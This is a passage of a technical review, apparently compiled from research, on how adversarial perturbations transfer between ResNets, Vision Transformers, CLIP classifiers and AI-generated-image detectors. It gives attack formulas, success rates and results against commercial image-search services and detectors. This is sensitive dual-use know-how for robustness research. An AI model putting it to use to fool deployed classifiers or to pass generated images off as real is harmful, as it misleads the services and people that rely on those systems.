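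Mahmood and colleagues grouped ResNets, Big Transfer models and Vision Transformers into three families and concluded that transfer is generally low between families and high within them. They noted one exception in the two Big Transfer models, where attacks made on one fooled the other only 24.9% and 28.0% of the time. Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the smaller Big Transfer model twice as often as attacks made on the larger one did.

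Attacks can also transfer poorly between Vision Transformers. Attacks crafted on ViT-L/16 fooled ViT-B/16 on 90.9% of images when ViT-L/16 took 224-pixel images, but on only 28.0% when it took 512-pixel images. Attacks from the 512-pixel model fooled a ResNet-50 at least as often. A difference in image size can therefore reduce transfer as much as a difference in architecture.

Adversarial examples made on Big Transfer models, which are convolutional, fooled the ResNets only 18% of the time on average, about half the rate for examples made on the Vision Transformers. If the split between convolution and attention determined transfer, the Big Transfer examples should have fooled the ResNets more often than the Vision Transformer examples did.

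On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues used half the attack budget. They also trained an independent copy of each model and tested attacks made on one copy against the other. These attacks transferred 99.6% of the time for ViT-B/16 and 85.9% of the time for a 56-layer ResNet. The same basic attacks transferred from that ResNet to ViT-L/16 only 5.3% of the time, and from ViT-L/16 to the ResNet 13.0% of the time.

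### One perturbation can fool both

Because attacks often fail to transfer between a Vision Transformer and a Big Transfer model, a system could defend against them by picking one of the two at random for each image. MI-FGSM computed on the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 always fools that model but fools the larger Big Transfer model only 26.3% of the time, so it should succeed against this random choice about 63% of the time.

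Mahmood and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to both models can do much better. Their self-attention gradient attack takes each step along a blend of the two models' gradients:

$$G=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x}+\sum_{v}\alpha_v\,\phi_v\odot\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x}$$

The first sum runs over the convolutional networks and the second over the Vision Transformers. $L$ is each model's loss, and the weights $\alpha$ set how much each model counts. $\phi_v$ is a map of the transformer's attention over the image, and $\odot$ means that the attack multiplies the map and the gradient pixel by pixel.

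On ImageNet this attack succeeded 91.8% of the time against the random pair. The pair's rate is the average of the two models' rates, so those two rates add up to about 184%. The same altered image must therefore have fooled both models in at least 84% of cases. So for most images, some perturbation within the budget fools both architectures. PGD and MI-FGSM usually fail to find it because they follow only one model's gradient.

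### The 2026 benchmark

An attacker who has only a ResNet can't blend in the transformer's gradient, so in practice it matters how closely a better attack on the ResNet alone can match one that uses both gradients. Wang and colleagues give the broadest comparison. They computed most of their untargeted attacks on the same ResNet-50, using 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible set, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten iterations.

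Besides the ResNet-50 itself, their undefended victims were three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers. The transformers were a plain ViT, Swin, and two designs that borrow from convolutional networks, PiT and Visformer. Success rates in per cent for six of the attacks were:

| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
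|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| DIM | 71.0 | 66.2 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 45.3 |
| BSR | 96.8 | 95.6 | 90.8 | 54.3 | 79.9 | 89.3 | 84.7 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 80.8 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 |

DIM, BSR and OPS are input-transformation attacks, which compute the gradient on altered copies of the image. DIM resizes the image at random and pads it back to its original size. BSR cuts it into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. OPS combines many random transformations with random perturbations. MEF instead searches for a perturbation whose neighbours also have high loss, so that small differences between the source and victim models matter less.

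These rates include images that the victim models would have mislabelled without an attack. Such images can't account for much of the error in the ViT column, because the ViT mislabelled only 7.5% of images under the plain iterative attack, and its error rate without any attack is unlikely to be higher.

The gap in attack success rate between VGG-16 and the plain ViT is 43 percentage points with MI-FGSM and 8 with OPS. Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since the success rate on VGG-16 cannot exceed 100%. OPS fails on 1.2% of images for VGG-16 and 9.4% for the ViT, so the ViT still resists about eight times as many of these attacks, although OPS succeeds on more than 90% of images against both models.

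The plain ViT is the outlier among the transformers. MI-FGSM fools Swin 9 points less often than Inception-v3, but it fools Inception-v3 20 points less often than VGG-16. BSR fools Visformer and Inception-v3 almost equally often. A study would therefore find a small gap between the architectures if its only victims were Inception-v3 and Swin, and a very large one if they were VGG-16 and the plain ViT.

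Some strong attacks still fool transformers much less often than they fool convolutional networks. *NAT* (2025), which is trained to disrupt individual neurons in VGG-16, fooled 16 convolutional networks 84.0% of the time on average, but seven transformers only 25.0% of the time. It fooled models that combine convolution and attention 53.6% of the time.

### Why gradients from altered copies transfer better

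The source model's gradient can be thought of as having two parts. Following the first would also raise the victim's loss, because both models rely on some of the same image features, such as the outline of a dog's ear. The second depends on how the source's filters line up with the pixels of that image, and following it has no effect on the victim. PGD does not separate the two parts and uses much of its perturbation budget on the second.

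Resizing the image or shifting it by a few pixels changes how the filters line up with it, but the ear remains recognizable. The part of the gradient that depends on filter alignment therefore varies from copy to copy, while the part that depends on the ear stays roughly the same. Averaging the gradient over many copies cancels much of the part that varies.

*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), which builds on OPS, uses this average in each iteration:

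$$\bar g=\frac{1}{N_eN_p+1}\Big(\nabla_x J(x^t,y)+\sum_{\delta}\sum_{op}\nabla_x J\big(op(x^t+\delta),y\big)\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is one of $N_e$ random perturbations, and for each one the attack draws $N_p$ random transformations $op$. The gradient passes back through the transformation, so it is taken with respect to the pixels of the original image. The attack then adds $\bar g$ to its momentum as in MI-FGSM.

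A toy calculation shows how much averaging can help. Suppose that for each pixel value the shared part of the gradient is 0.1 and the source-specific part is random with a standard deviation of 1. With one copy, the sign of the gradient agrees with that of the shared part for 54% of pixel values. Averaging 100 independent copies cuts the standard deviation to 0.1, and the sign agrees for 84%. In practice, copies of one image are not independent, so the gain is smaller.

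Adding more convolutional source models helps much less than switching to OPS. When Wang and colleagues used MI-FGSM to attack ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, the success rate on the plain ViT rose from 14.5% to 32.2%. OPS reached 90.6% using ResNet-50 alone, although it computes far more gradients per iteration.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), another recent attack computed on ResNet and VGG sources, also made its largest gains on transformer victims. The paper gives a similar explanation, that many earlier attacks rely on features specific to convolutional networks and overfit to them.

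### When resizing makes an attack worse

If averaging helps by removing noise, it should help less when the source's gradient has little noise to begin with. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found that it can do harm. They ran MI-FGSM from two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained, with and without the random resizing and padding that DIM uses. The budget was 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images, and the success rates in per cent were:

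| Source | Resizing | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Off | 51.9 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 48.3 |
| Standard | On | 66.5 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 64.6 |
| Adversarially trained | Off | 86.0 | 82.3 | 68.6 | 66.9 |
| Adversarially trained | On | 80.9 | 75.5 | 55.5 | 50.7 |

Resizing raised the standard source's average by 14.6 points and lowered the adversarially trained source's by 10.3 points. The gap between the two averages widened as the amount of resizing increased.

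The source model's training also affects transfer in the table. With no resizing, attacks made on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 82.3% of the time, compared with 34.9% for attacks made on the standard ResNet-50. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports that attacks from adversarially trained sources transfer better within convolutional networks, within Vision Transformers, and from each to the other.

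Jiang and Chen then varied only the size of the perturbations used in training, again with ResNet-50 as the source, and attacked Swin-B on 500 images:

| Training budget (out of 255) | 0 (standard) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.2% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 62.2% | 44.4% |
| With resizing | 54.2% | 82.9% | 79.1% | 65.9% | 51.3% | 37.8% |
| Change in points | +13.0 | −5.5 | −6.9 | −12.5 | −10.9 | −6.6 |

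Attacks transfer best from a slightly robust source model. A training budget of 0.5 more than doubled the success rate of plain MI-FGSM, but most of that advantage was gone at a budget of 8. The pattern was similar against ViT-B, except that resizing made almost no difference at training budgets of 0.5 and 1 and clearly reduced success only at 2 and above.

Jiang and Chen explain the effect as a trade between noise and bias. In their simplified model, the gradient is a fixed signal plus random noise, and $\rho$ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The squared alignment between the gradient and the useful direction is

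$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\ \text{ without resizing,}\qquad \frac{c^2\rho}{\rho+k}\ \text{ with it.}$$

Resizing rotates the signal by a small angle whose cosine is $c$. After averaging, the ratio of noise to remaining signal is $k$ times what it was before. Setting the two expressions equal shows that resizing helps only when $\rho$ is below $(c^2-k)/(1-c^2)$.

For example, if $c=0.95$ and $k=0.1$, the threshold for $\rho$ is about 8. Jiang and Chen measured $\rho$ as 1.0 for the standard ResNet-50 and 37.3 for the adversarially trained one. Resizing would raise the standard model's squared alignment from 0.50 to 0.82 and lower the adversarially trained model's from 0.97 to 0.90.

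Direct measurements mostly support this account. Averaging over 20 resized copies cut the variance of the standard ResNet-50's gradient to about 6% of its original level, but raised the adversarially trained model's to 138%. The resizing shifted both gradients by about the same amount.

One model, the ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 8, does not fit the proposed mechanism. Its gradient is noisy and averaging cleans it up well, yet resizing still reduced its success rate by 6.6 points. A version of the theory also predicted the direction of the effect correctly for only two of seven new sources. Jiang and Chen therefore present the mechanism as a possible explanation and are more confident in the effect itself, although it was close to zero on CIFAR-100.

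Anyone who tests a defence with resizing left on by default risks overestimating the defended model's robustness, because resizing weakens attacks that use an adversarially trained source.

### From Vision Transformers to ResNets

Wang and colleagues tested ten attacks generated on a Vision Transformer, all of which change how the transformer works during the attack, in most cases by altering its internal gradients. Against ResNet-50, the attacks succeeded between 24.6% and 76.8% of the time, with a median of about 50%. Two widely used ones, TGR and ATT, reached 57.9% and 61.1%. The study did not report results for plain MI-FGSM from a Vision Transformer.

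The closest comparison for transfer from ResNet-50 to a Vision Transformer is a set of 17 attacks that adapt the source model similarly. Their success rates against the plain ViT ranged from 14.2% to 75.3%, with a median of 26%. This agrees with the 2021 finding that attacks transfer more easily from Vision Transformers to ResNets than the reverse, but the two sets contain different methods, which could explain some of the difference.

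*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) avoids that problem by testing the same attacks in both directions between Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16. Every method did significantly worse from Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 than in the other direction.

*The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2023) found the same asymmetry at a much smaller perturbation budget. The researchers used a ViT, two ResNets and three models they classed as hybrids, all pre-trained on the standard ImageNet set, and trained a new last layer on each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. They attacked only images that all six models labelled correctly, using ten iterations of PGD at 4/255.

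Each model got one score for how well its adversarial examples fooled the other five, and another for how easily the others' examples fooled it. On CIFAR-100, the ViT scored 0.88 as a source and 0.30 as a victim. The ResNets averaged 0.59 and 0.96, and the hybrids were in between on both. The trend was the same on CIFAR-10 and much weaker on STL-10. Because all six models were pre-trained on the same images, a larger training set for the ViT can't explain the asymmetry here, though their training methods still differed.

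### Why papers give different rates for the same attack

Three of the studies above used adversarial images made on a standard ResNet-50 to attack a ViT, with a budget of about 16/255. Mahmood and colleagues report a transfer rate of 23.8%, Wang and colleagues 14.5%, and Jiang and Chen 34.9%. Mahmood and colleagues' figure is the highest from three attacks, measured on images that both models had labelled correctly. Jiang and Chen's rate is more than twice that of Wang and colleagues, even though both are for MI-FGSM on all images.

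Software accounts for some of this. Jiang and Chen ran MI-FGSM from the same standard ResNet-50 to the same Swin-B in two public code libraries and got 40.9% in one and 23.9% in the other. The libraries have different defaults for the number of iterations, step size and image preparation. Resizing added 13.2 points for this pair in the first library but only 0.2 in the second, which Wang and colleagues maintain. The scissors effect had the same direction in both libraries, so its direction is better established than its size.

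The budget matters at least as much. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, attacked from ViT-B/16 with TGR and ATT, as Wang and colleagues did, and also used ten iterations. Their rates are far lower:

| Attack | Victim | Wang and colleagues, 16/255 | Gao and colleagues, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGR | Inception-v3 | 61.4% | 37.3% |
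| TGR | Visformer | 69.2% | 30.6% |
| TGR | ResNet | 57.9% (50 layers) | 19.7% (101 layers) |
| ATT | Inception-v3 | 63.0% | 41.8% |
| ATT | Visformer | 75.0% | 40.4% |
| ATT | ResNet | 61.1% (50 layers) | 25.6% (101 layers) |

The drop in the bottom row for each attack may not be due to the two studies' use of different ResNets. The rates on Visformer fell by about as much, so the halved budget and other differences in set-up could account for the whole drop.

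Transfer also depends on which transformer is the source. In Gao and colleagues' tests against ResNet-101, the TGR attack succeeded 19.7% of the time from ViT-B/16, 38.8% from CaiT, 45.9% from DeiT and 50.4% from Visformer. Gao and colleagues' own attack, which strengthens the low and middle spatial frequencies that Vision Transformers rely on, raised the ViT-B/16 rate to 35.9%.

Wang and colleagues point out two more reasons why results disagree. The same model name can refer to different weights, because the maintainers of a popular library have released newer ResNet weights that are harder to fool. Some studies also test adversarial examples without saving them as ordinary image files, which skips the rounding that a real upload involves.

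### Do transformers transfer to each other more evenly?

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested transfer among convolutional networks and among transformers, but not between the two families. They attacked four convolutional networks and three transformers on medical images of tissue, skin, retinas and chest X-rays, using seven attacks and five budgets. The average success rate was always between 91.1% and 93.4% between transformers. Between convolutional networks it ranged from 72.0% to 82.4%, with ResNet-50 the hardest to fool and Inception-v3 the easiest. Curl and colleagues inferred that transformers share more of their weaknesses than convolutional networks do.

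A simpler explanation is that the models had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and Curl and colleagues did not train them further on medical images. Such models would mislabel most of the pictures even without an attack, since random guessing among the nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time.

The results look like what we would expect if the attacks had little effect. Between transformers, the success rate stayed between 91.4% and 92.8% as the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255. The six attacks computed on a single source model, from one-step FGSM to much stronger methods, all transferred between 80.5% and 81.4% of the time, although their transfer rates normally differ widely.

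On ordinary photographs, attacks transfer unevenly between transformers. Gao and colleagues used MI-FGSM to generate attacks on ViT-B/16. These attacks fooled four other transformers between 51% and 55% of the time, but they fooled Visformer only 23.1% of the time, less often than the convolutional Inception-v3 (30.9%).

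## Do attacks transfer to and from CLIP classifiers?

Attacks transfer in both directions, but not easily with standard methods. In the fullest comparison, standard attacks computed on another model lower the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP classifiers by only about 2 to 8 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255, even though CLIP is the easiest of the three to fool when the attacker has full access to the model. Most existing attacks also transfer poorly when computed on CLIP. Methods designed around CLIP transfer much better. One of them made MobileNets, a family of small convolutional networks, label 85.1% of ImageNet images "hen", though it needed a budget of 32/255.

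That last figure is for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. The attacks in the earlier sections fit a new perturbation to each image. A 40% success rate is harder to reach with a universal perturbation, because the same pattern has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

### From ImageNet classifiers to CLIP

Few researchers have measured how often ordinary untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers also fool zero-shot CLIP. The fullest table is in Wang, Jia and colleagues' benchmark, whose white-box results showed CLIP to be so fragile. They also computed attacks on a substitute model and applied them to standard and CLIP classifiers. The substitute was probably a convolutional network, because the standard ResNets suffered most. Accuracy in per cent under MI-FGSM at 8/255 was:

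| Victim architecture | Standard: no attack | Standard: attacked | CLIP: no attack | CLIP: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 47.9 | 59.9 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.2 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 54.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 79.3 | 66.9 | 62.6 |

The standard ResNets lost about 30 points, while CLIP lost about 8 with a ResNet encoder and 2 to 4 with a Vision Transformer encoder. The figures under attack come from 1,000 images and those without attack from a larger set, so sampling error alone could shift each difference by a point or two, which is nearly as much as CLIP lost with a Vision Transformer encoder.

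CLIP can be easy to fool with full access to the model and still resist transferred attacks. To fool CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, the transferred MI-FGSM attack needed a median change of about 12/255, more than 200 times as much as DeepFool needed with full access. For the standard ResNet-50, it needed about 8/255, 15 times as much as DeepFool. Images therefore lie very close to CLIP's decision boundary, but a perturbation computed on another model mostly moves them in directions that don't cross it.

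These rates probably understate what an attacker could do today. The benchmark used FGSM, the plain iterative attack, MI-FGSM and DIM, and none of them lowered CLIP's accuracy far below the figures above. Newer attacks such as OPS fool an ordinary Vision Transformer far more often than MI-FGSM does, and CLIP may be just as vulnerable to them. The benchmark also doesn't show whether a ResNet or a Vision Transformer is the better source model for attacking CLIP, because it used only one source.

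Some indirect evidence suggests that ImageNet classifiers and CLIP share weaknesses. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), gradients from ImageNet-trained models, including a ResNet-50 and a ViT, helped a query attack on CLIP. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) includes CLIP in its tests of targeted attacks from slightly robust ResNet-50s.

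### How class names change the success rate

A zero-shot classifier can only predict one of the class names it is given, so whether an attack succeeds can depend on the list. Suppose that after an attack on a photograph of a Labrador, CLIP's cosine similarity between the image and each name is 0.28 for "dog", 0.27 for "golden retriever", 0.26 for "Labrador retriever" and 0.21 for "cat". The attack succeeds if the list contains only the two breeds, because CLIP predicts "golden retriever", but it fails if the list is "dog" and "cat", because CLIP predicts "dog".

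ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many similar ones, so an untargeted attack can cause an error with a small change to the image. Similar classes make targeted attacks harder, because an image pushed towards "hen" may be classified as "cock" or "partridge" instead.

Changing the wording around the class names has less effect than changing the list of names. When Wang, Jia and colleagues replaced the usual 80 handwritten sentences per class with learned prompts, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder was 2.6 points more accurate before the transferred attack and 1.8 points more accurate after it. Fort's altered image of an aeroplane is labelled "frog" or "toad" depending on the list. Either label counts as a success for an untargeted attack, but a strict test for the target class "frog" would count "toad" as a failure.

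### Ordinary attacks computed on CLIP

*MF-CLIP* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) found that unmodified CLIP was no better than other models as a source of attacks on unknown classifiers, despite its large and varied training set.

They attribute this to small margins, where the margin is the difference between an image's cosine similarity with the correct name and its cosine similarity with a wrong one. When they plotted CLIP's image vectors for 37 breeds of cat and dog, the cats and dogs formed two separate groups, but the breeds within each group were crowded together. Small margins make CLIP easy to fool, but they may also make the attacks transfer less well, since a perturbation just large enough to make CLIP confuse two neighboring breeds may not disturb the features another classifier uses. The plot is weak evidence, though, because it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, which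 can distort distances.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to widen its margins, using images that did not overlap with the victims' training data. They used the fine-tuned model to train a generator, a second network that produces an untargeted perturbation for each image. The attack beat the best earlier method by an average of 15.23% across seven datasets and three convolutional victims. The fine-tuned source has learned to separate a fixed set of classes, so it is no longer the zero-shot CLIP attacked in other studies.

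Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compare sources more directly in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. They ran the same targeted attacks from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and from a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder, at a perturbation budget of 32/255. One of these attacks, FFT, adjusts each image to strengthen features of the target class and weaken those of the original. It succeeded 65.3% of the time from the ResNet-50 and 11.2% of the time from CLIP, averaged over seven families of victim models.

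Nearly all of that drop was on convolutional victims. On DenseNets, for example, FFT fell from 94.5% to 11.0%, but on Vision Transformers only from 26.5% to 23.6%. At 16/255, CLIP was the better source against Vision Transformers (5.5% versus 1.8%). Small margins can't fully explain CLIP's apparent weakness as a source. Part of it may come from testing a Vision Transformer encoder mostly against convolutional networks.

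### UnivIntruder: one perturbation, steered by words

Xu and colleagues designed an attack, UnivIntruder, specifically for CLIP. The attacker needs a public CLIP model, a public set of images and the victim's full list of class names, but not access to the victim or its training data. The attack produces a single perturbation $T$ that should make any image look like the target class.

A simple approach would be to move each altered image's vector towards the text vector for "hen". UnivIntruder works with changes in the vectors instead. With $E_I$ as the image encoder and $E_T$ as the text encoder, it computes

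$$D_x=E_I(x+T)-E_I(x),\qquad D_t=E_T(\text{target})-E_T(\text{original label}).$$

$D_x$ is the change the perturbation makes to the image's vector, and $D_t$ is the change from the original label's text vector to the target label's. The attack adjusts the perturbation to make $D_x$ and $D_t$ point in the same direction. Suppose all the attacker's images have a blue tint. If the attack used only the altered image's vector, part of the perturbation might just correct the tint, which would be useless on ordinary photographs. $D_x$ subtracts the original image's vector from the altered image's, so the tint's effect mostly cancels out.

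The attack also computes a direction $D_j$ for every other class name, from the original label to that name, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(D_x,D_t)}}{e^{\cos(D_x,D_t)}+\sum_j e^{\cos(D_x,D_j)}}.$$

This rewards movement towards the target and penalises movement towards any other class. At each of 5,000 steps, the attack adds the same $T$ to 64 images, randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and flips the results, and blanks out three patches. It then updates $T$ and clips it to the budget. For the ImageNet tests, the training images came from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, after Xu and colleagues had removed the 1,000 classes used by the victim models.

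With "hen" as the target class, the average success rate in per cent for each family of ImageNet classifiers was:

| Victim family | Budget 32/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 85.1 | 49.4 |
| DenseNet | 80.1 | 38.1 |
| ResNet | 77.2 | 35.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4 | 32.9 |
| VGG | 65.8 | 30.6 |
| ViT | 63.4 | 14.1 |
| Swin | 40.8 | 12.7 |

Attacks succeeded least often against the two transformer families at both budgets. Halving the budget from 32/255 to 16/255 cut the success rate by a little more than half on ResNets and by more than three quarters on Vision Transformers. Ten volunteers who knew the field could see most of the perturbations at 32/255, but they judged 64.5% of the images at 16/255 to have no visible perturbation.

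"Hen" was an easy target. At 32/255, the success rate on ResNets was also above 75% for "amphibious vehicle", "jeans" and "sombrero", but only 38.8% for "Labrador retriever". This fits Zhang and colleagues' point about crowded classes, since ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds. The rate also depends on how success is defined. On Swin at 16/255, "hen" was the top prediction for 12.7% of images but among the top five for 95.9%.

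The advantage that transformers had on ImageNet disappeared on CIFAR-100. With "bicycle" as the target, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time on Vision Transformers and 95.3% on ResNets. With "road", it succeeded 93.1% of the time on Vision Transformers and only 14.6% on ResNets. The transformers in this test had been pre-trained elsewhere and fine-tuned for just seven passes over the data, which may have left them with features closer to CLIP's.

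Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. Without the random transformations, the rate on ImageNet ResNets fell from 77.6% to 2.4%, so these transformations matter even more here than they do for the attacks from ResNet-50. Without the other class names in the loss, the rate fell to 20.4%. The subtraction is the most distinctive idea in the method but contributes least, since using plain vectors instead of the differences only lowered the rate to 66.8%.

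Publishing inexact class names seems to offer little protection against the attack. When Xu and colleagues gave the attack reworded names, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", the rate on ImageNet ResNets fell only from 77.6% to 74.5%. Rewording the names did not undo Fort's attacks on CLIP either.

The same perturbation worked on four commercial image-search services at 16/255. The services returned hens, hen-like objects or other birds for 53% to 84% of 100 altered photographs, depending on the service. Counting only hens, the rate was above 40% for each service. An ImageNet test would count another bird as a failure, so the 53% to 84% range is not comparable with the table.

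### X-Transfer: one perturbation from many CLIP encoders

UnivIntruder uses one CLIP model to attack ordinary classifiers. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) uses many CLIP models to attack other CLIP models. Its main attack is untargeted and needs no class names. The method optimizes one perturbation to make each altered image's vector as different as possible from the clean image's vector.

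The attack draws on a pool of 16, 32 or 64 image encoders, but computing gradients through all of them at every step would be slow. It therefore picks a quarter of the pool each time, choosing the encoders with the highest values of

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}.$$

$R_i$ is a running average of the attack's loss on encoder $i$, which is high when the perturbation does not yet fool that encoder. The second term is large for encoders the attack has rarely used, where $n_i$ is the number of times encoder $i$ has been used and $n$ is the total for all encoders. The attack therefore uses the encoders that are harder to fool more often, but still returns to the others before long.

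Huang and colleagues tested the result on nine CLIP encoders that were not in the pool, two of them ResNets and seven Vision Transformers, at a budget of 12/255. They define success as the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys, so a fall from 60% to 30% counts as 50%. They also tested universal perturbations made by other methods on ordinary classifiers. Average success rates with ImageNet images were:

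| Source of the universal perturbation | Success on nine CLIP encoders |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152 classifier (two methods) | 23.6% and 24.3% |
| GoogLeNet classifier | 27.0% |
| DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classifiers together | 30.9% |
| One CLIP encoder | 31.2% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 CLIP encoders | 56.0% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 32 | 62.8% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 63.4% |

Universal perturbations from ordinary ImageNet classifiers transfer to CLIP. They removed a larger share of CLIP's accuracy than Wang, Jia and colleagues' per-image attacks did, but they used a 50% larger perturbation budget and mostly different victim models, so the comparison doesn't show that universal perturbations transfer better.

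A single CLIP encoder was no better as a source of attacks than three ordinary classifiers together. Most of X-Transfer's advantage comes from using more encoders, and its rule for selecting them adds little. Averaged over eight datasets, the attack success rate was 48.4% with the single encoder, 66.9% with encoders picked at random from a pool of 16, and 69.2% with encoders picked from that pool by the rule.

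Huang and colleagues show the rate for each victim only in charts, but the ImageNet average of 63.4% implies a minimum for the Vision Transformers. Even if the 64-encoder attack had destroyed all the accuracy of both ResNets, the seven Vision Transformers must have lost about 53% of theirs on average. When the attack used a single type of CLIP encoder as its source, perturbations from Vision Transformers transferred to convolutional encoders, but those from ResNets did poorly against Vision Transformers. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (2023) likewise reports strong transfer from CLIP's Vision Transformer encoders to its ConvNeXt ones.

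The rates vary widely between datasets, partly because the datasets have different numbers of class names. On CIFAR-10, the attack with 64 encoders scored 87.6%, which means it left CLIP doing little better than guessing. A model that falls from 90% accuracy to guessing among ten names still gets 10% right, which counts as 89% success on this measure.

The effect of the class names is even clearer in the targeted version of X-Transfer. Huang and colleagues chose ten target texts and added each in turn to the list as an extra class. With 64 encoders, the altered image matched the attacker's text 100.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten other class names, and 57.2% of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000. A real classifier's list would not normally include the attacker's text, so the image would receive the closest name already on the list.

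### Detectors of generated images

Some studies test transfer outside object recognition, on detectors that label a picture as real or AI-generated. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues, 2024) compared four convolutional detectors, three built on ResNet-50 and one on ConvNeXt, with four built on CLIP's Vision Transformer encoders or a closely related encoder. The CLIP-based detectors have extra layers trained for the task, so they are not zero-shot classifiers and do not use class names.

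De Rosa and colleagues attacked 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images. With full access to the detectors, all three of their per-image attacks fooled every detector every time. When attacks made on one family of detectors were tested on the other, the success rate stayed below 46% at the weaker of two attack strengths and below 64% at the stronger. They measured the strength of their PGD attack by the perturbation's overall size instead of its largest pixel change, so these figures don't correspond to a budget such as 8/255. With full access, their universal attack fooled each detector more than 70% of the time, but less often than the per-image attacks did.

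Transfer was also uneven among the convolutional detectors. Attacks transferred easily between the ConvNeXt detector and two of the ResNet-50 detectors, but not from those three to the remaining ResNet-50. Of the four, only that ResNet-50 downsampled in its first layer, and this difference affected transfer more than whether the network was a ResNet or a ConvNeXt.

The noise looked different in the two families. De Rosa and colleagues computed the average spectrum of the perturbations, which shows how much of the noise is fine detail (high frequencies) and how much is broad variation (low frequencies). Noise computed on the convolutional detectors was mostly at medium to high frequencies and spread evenly in all directions. Noise from the CLIP-based detectors was at medium to low frequencies and formed a cross, which they trace to the Vision Transformer's square patches.

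In a separate test, De Rosa and colleagues filtered fine detail out of unattacked images. The CLIP-based detector still performed at its best when the filter kept frequencies up to 0.2, while a comparable ResNet-50 detector needed frequencies up to 0.3. If each family relies on different frequencies, much of the noise computed on one will fall at frequencies the other doesn't use. But the families differ in pre-training as well as architecture, so only the cross shape is clearly due to the patches.

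Transfer between the families also depended on which error the attacker wanted to cause. The convolutional detectors were vulnerable to attacks that made them classify generated images as real. The CLIP-based detectors were more vulnerable to attacks that made them classify real photographs as generated, but only at strengths that visibly distorted the picture.

Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, found a sharper difference of this kind when attacking a ResNet-18 detector. The attacker first collected the detector's scores for 9,000 images and trained a small network to predict those scores from CLIP's image vectors. The attacker then ran 40-step PGD at 8/255 through CLIP and the small network, without querying the detector again. This was not a pure transfer attack, because it required the 9,000 initial queries.

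Of 117 generated images that the detector had labelled correctly, 45 (38%) passed as real after the attack. None of the 122 attacked photographs passed as generated. The detector's threshold may have made the attack on generated images easier, since an image was labelled generated only if it scored at least about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower threshold would hardly have helped the attack on real photographs. Unaltered generated images scored 0.909 higher on average than the attacked photographs, and no score can exceed 1, so the attacked photographs can't have averaged more than 0.091.

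This was one detector from one training run, but the direction agrees with De Rosa and colleagues' results for convolutional detectors. One possible reason is that an attacker may only need to damage the generator's traces to pass off a generated image as real, but has to add traces that the detector recognises to make a photograph look generated. A ResNet may not respond to the added traces that fool CLIP.

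## Which classifiers best resist attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label?

CLIP best resists targeted attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, followed by the Vision Transformer and then the ResNet. In the most direct comparison, the same attack produced the target class on 15.3% of images against another ResNet-50, 3.9% against a Vision Transformer and 0.4% against zero-shot CLIP. This ranking depends heavily on the source model. Using a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the source raised the rate on CLIP to 26.7%, and one attack computed on CLIP fooled Vision Transformers far more often than ResNets. A low rate therefore mostly shows that the source and victim are poorly matched, and is only weak evidence that the victim itself is robust.

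### Why a single target class is harder to reach

An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong labels for any image. If an attack always made the classifier choose one of these at random, its success rate would be 100% as an untargeted attack and about 0.1% as a targeted one.

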